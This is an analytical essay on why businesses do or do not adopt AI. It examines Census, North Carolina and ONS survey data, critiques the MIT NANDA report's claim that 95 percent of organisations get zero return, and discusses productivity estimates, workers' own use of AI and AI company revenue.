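The Census Bureau asked only firms that did not plan to use AI in the next six months for their reasons. These made up 56.2 percent of American firms, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. The most detailed breakdown of the reasons comes from North Carolina, whose results closely match the national ones. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* gives most of these figures, and a summary by the NC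 Department of Commerce adds the one for immature technology. Firms could choose more than one reason.

| Reason for not planning to use AI | Share of firms with no plans |
|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 63% |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | 22% |
| Privacy or security | 22% |
| Technology not mature enough | 13% |
| Too expensive | 7% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 6% |

Nationally, Poets & Quants (2026) reports that 61.6 percent chose "not applicable". If that figure describes the same group, then 0.562 × 0.616, or about 35 percent of all American firms, neither plan to use AI nor think it applies to them. This looks like even better evidence for the argument than the British 39 percent, but "not applicable" could mean several things.

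A company that sees no use for a language model may be right. A roofer can't use a chatbot to lay tiles. If the owner of a roofing company writes three quotes a week, saving ten minutes on each may not justify the effort of learning to use a chatbot and checking what it writes. Adoption is lowest in industries such as farming, transport and construction, where most of the work is physical, as we would expect if many firms had judged correctly.

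Some companies may also hold back because they don't know what the models can do. The same roofer may never have thought of using one for quotes. Bonney and colleagues report that among firms whose workers use generative AI, 85 percent use it for writing or editing, and almost every business has something to write. Only 22 percent of firms with no plans to use AI chose lack of knowledge as a reason, but people are poor judges of what they don't know. An owner who has never seen a model find the cancellation clause in a supplier's contract has no reason to think there is anything to learn.

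The survey question could also be a poor one. When the Bureau first asked it, two years earlier, it concerned only the use of AI in producing goods or services, and about 81 percent of firms with no plans to use AI chose "not applicable". That share has since fallen, probably in part because the wording changed, though some of the fall may reflect what firms have learned. The answer still combines firms that tried AI and found it useless with firms that never looked into it. A better survey would ask whether anyone at the firm had tried AI on a specific job, such as writing a quote, and what had happened.

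The roofer's answer is easier to believe than a publisher's would be. The Economic Innovation Group notes that even in the information sector, which includes publishing and software, more than six in ten firms were not using AI for any function. If many of those firms also chose "not applicable", it seems more likely that they didn't know how they could use AI or misread the question. For most small firms outside office work, I expect the answer is roughly right about the main job but less reliable about the paperwork.

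### Skills, security and work that stays the same

Few firms in the American survey blamed cost or skills, but the Bureau asked only firms with no plans to use AI. A firm that wanted to use AI but couldn't find anyone to set it up would probably have said it was planning to, or that it was unsure, as 22 percent of firms did. The question therefore left out many of the firms for which skills and cost would matter most. ONS, which did not limit its 2026 question this way, found that lack of expertise was one of the most common barriers. About 18 percent of firms with 100 to 249 employees cited it.

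A barrier that a firm reports may not be what stops it from adopting AI. In the 2023 survey, 21 percent of the best-managed tenth of British firms cited lack of expertise as a barrier, compared with 12 percent of the worst-managed tenth. The best-managed firms were also more likely to cite uncertainty about regulation. Yet well-managed firms adopted AI more often. They had presumably thought about it enough to see the difficulties.

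Security is a more serious alternative explanation for why companies hold back, since firms in North Carolina cited it as often as lack of knowledge. A clinic may know which letters a model could draft and still refuse to send patients' records to another company. Legal liability seems to matter less to British firms. The ONS, which asks about it in some detail, found that regulatory concerns were among the less common barriers in 2026.

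The ONS list of reasons doesn't include records that are too disorganised for a model to use, old software that won't connect to one, or work that several departments would have to reorganise. A firm could mention these only under "Other", so the results don't show how important they are.

Firms' behavior after adopting AI provides some indirect evidence. In North Carolina, 63 percent of firms using AI had made no changes to their operations to support it. Only 16 percent had developed new workflows, and the same share had trained their staff. Early factory owners got little from electricity largely because they, too, made few changes to their operations. If the same problem limits AI, its use could remain shallow even after every firm has found a task for it.

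### The claim that 95 percent get no return

In August 2025 a much more dramatic figure appeared in the press. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote in the summary of *The GenAI Divide* that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" from generative AI. Their report came from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a group that works on infrastructure for AI agents. Fortune (2025) reported that the finding had spooked investors.

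The report is based on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. The 95 percent figure seems to come from a chart showing how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool.

| Tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
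| Tools built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

Of every 100 organisations in the second row, 40 had never investigated a tool for a specific task, 40 had investigated one but never run a pilot, 15 had run a pilot but had no success to report, and 5 had successfully implemented one. By the report's own figures, therefore, 75 percent of the organisations that piloted such a tool had not succeeded. The figure rises to 95 percent only if it includes organisations that never ran a pilot. For general-purpose models, 20 percent of the organisations that ran a pilot had not succeeded.

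Some of those 15 may not have failed either. The research lasted from January to June 2025, and according to the report, large companies took nine months or more to go from a pilot to full implementation. A pilot that was going well in June would not yet have counted as a success.

The standard for success was also high. A tool for a specific task counted only if users or executives had described it as having "a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L impact" (P&L is profit and loss). A tool that saved a small team an hour a day might not qualify, and nobody measured the savings. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School, who pointed out that "unsuccessful" on this definition does not mean "zero returns". Werbach found no other support for the 95 percent figure in the NANDA report and called on NANDA to release its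 data or retract the report.

Marketing AI Institute quotes another definition from the study, under which the researchers measured the return six months after the pilot. Because the research ended in June 2025, a company could meet this definition only if it finished its pilot by about December 2024, using models that are now long out of date.

The sample is another weakness. If the 5 percent refers to the 52 organisations where NANDA held interviews, it represents two or three of them. The report warns that its figures are only "directionally accurate" and that sample sizes varied. It also presents other numbers carelessly. It says in one place that sales and marketing received about 50 percent of AI budgets and in another about 70 percent, but these figures show how executives divided an imaginary $100, not what they actually spent.

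The claim changed again in the press. An early article in Fortune (2025) said that about 5 percent of pilots achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", a much narrower success than the report's chart describes. It also gave the sample as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, neither of which matches the report.

BigDATAwire notes that some critics question NANDA's neutrality because of its ties to companies developing ways for AI agents to work together. The report does attribute failure to tools that can't learn or remember, and recommends ones that can. Fortune saw no sign that NANDA had skewed the results, but advised readers to consider the source.

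Fortune also compared the 95 percent with earlier figures. It cited the consulting firm Capgemini's finding that 88 percent of AI pilots never reached production, and S&P Global's finding that companies had abandoned 42 percent of generative AI pilots. These figures measure different things, since a company can abandon a pilot that was working, for example to save money, or put one into production that never pays for itself. A high failure rate is also not necessarily bad, because a company may use pilots to try ten ideas cheaply and keep the one that is good.

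General chatbots, which come with no particular task, did far better than tools built for one, which seems to contradict the argument about clear uses. A corporate lawyer told NANDA that her firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but that she kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting because she could guide it until she got what she needed. She had a clear use, and the supplier had named a similar one, but its tool produced rigid summaries that she could hardly adjust.

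The comparison between the two kinds of tool is still unfair. The report applies its strict definition of success only to specialised tools, and elsewhere describes the 40 percent for general-purpose models as organisations that "report deployment". It may have compared the share of organisations that had deployed chatbots with the share whose specialised tools had visibly changed the business.

### Returns across a whole company

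Yotzov and colleagues provide better evidence on returns, because they used large, representative samples and asked about effects of any size. Across the four countries, 89 percent of firms reported that AI had not changed their productivity over the previous three years. The average estimated gain was 0.29 percent. More than 90 percent reported no effect on employment.

The surveys ended in January 2026, and many of these firms had adopted AI only recently, so three years is a long period to ask about. Yotzov and colleagues also defined productivity as the volume of sales per employee. If AI helps an accounts department finish its monthly report a day early, this measure stays the same unless the firm then sells more or employs fewer people.

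We should also expect small gains because people spend little of their working time using AI. TechInformed reports an estimate that American workers spent 5.2 percent of their working hours using AI in early 2026. If AI let them do 20 percent more during those hours, output would rise by about 1 percent (0.052 × 0.2), and few executives could distinguish a change that small from the normal variation in a year's sales. So an executive can honestly report no effect even when AI has helped the staff.

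Some evidence is more favourable. TechInformed also describes a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, published in March, that found productivity gains. These varied by sector, and the bank expected them to strengthen during 2026. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI more broadly tended to report better performance, perhaps because AI helped them, or because successful firms have more money and better managers to try it with. The executives in the four-country survey expected a gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years, which is modest compared with the claims of companies selling AI but nearly five times what the executives had seen so far.

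### Workers who start before their employers

Workers seem to have found uses without waiting for their employers. The ONS reports that 55 percent of people in work in Great Britain used AI for work or education in mid-2026, compared with the 35 percent of firms that reported using it. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first counts people, many of whom work for large firms or in the public sector, which the business survey mostly leaves out. It also includes people who used a chatbot only for an evening class.

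The same firms answered both questions in the American survey. In 22.6 percent of them, employees had used AI for work in the last six months, but only 17.9 percent said that the business itself had used AI in the last two weeks. The longer period may explain part of the difference. The rest suggests that some employers don't count their staff's use of chatbots as the firm's use of AI. NANDA reported a much wider gap. Workers regularly used AI tools personally at over 90 percent of companies, while only 40 percent of companies had official subscriptions. But the respondents were people who attended conferences and agreed to discuss AI, and such people are likely to be keen users.

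This is some of the best evidence against the view that a supplier must name a use before people will adopt a technology. A worker with a dull email to write can try a chatbot without anyone's approval and see at once whether its draft is good enough. But the use is often light. In November 2025, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI for work, while only 12 percent had used it every day in the previous week. At most firms where employees used it, they used it for three or fewer kinds of task.

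Payment records can be used to check survey answers. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) uses bank records to track what small firms paid for AI services from 2019 to 2025. This avoids any dispute about what counts as "using AI", but it misses free chatbots, which are common in several British industries, and AI features included in other software.

AI companies' revenue shows that some customers value the technology a great deal. In November 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But revenue doesn't measure how much customers gained or how many customers there were. Allen suggests that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the industry's investment. A software company that runs coding agents all day can spend far more than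 a roofer would, so Anthropic's revenue could grow very quickly while most firms continue to say that AI does not apply to them.
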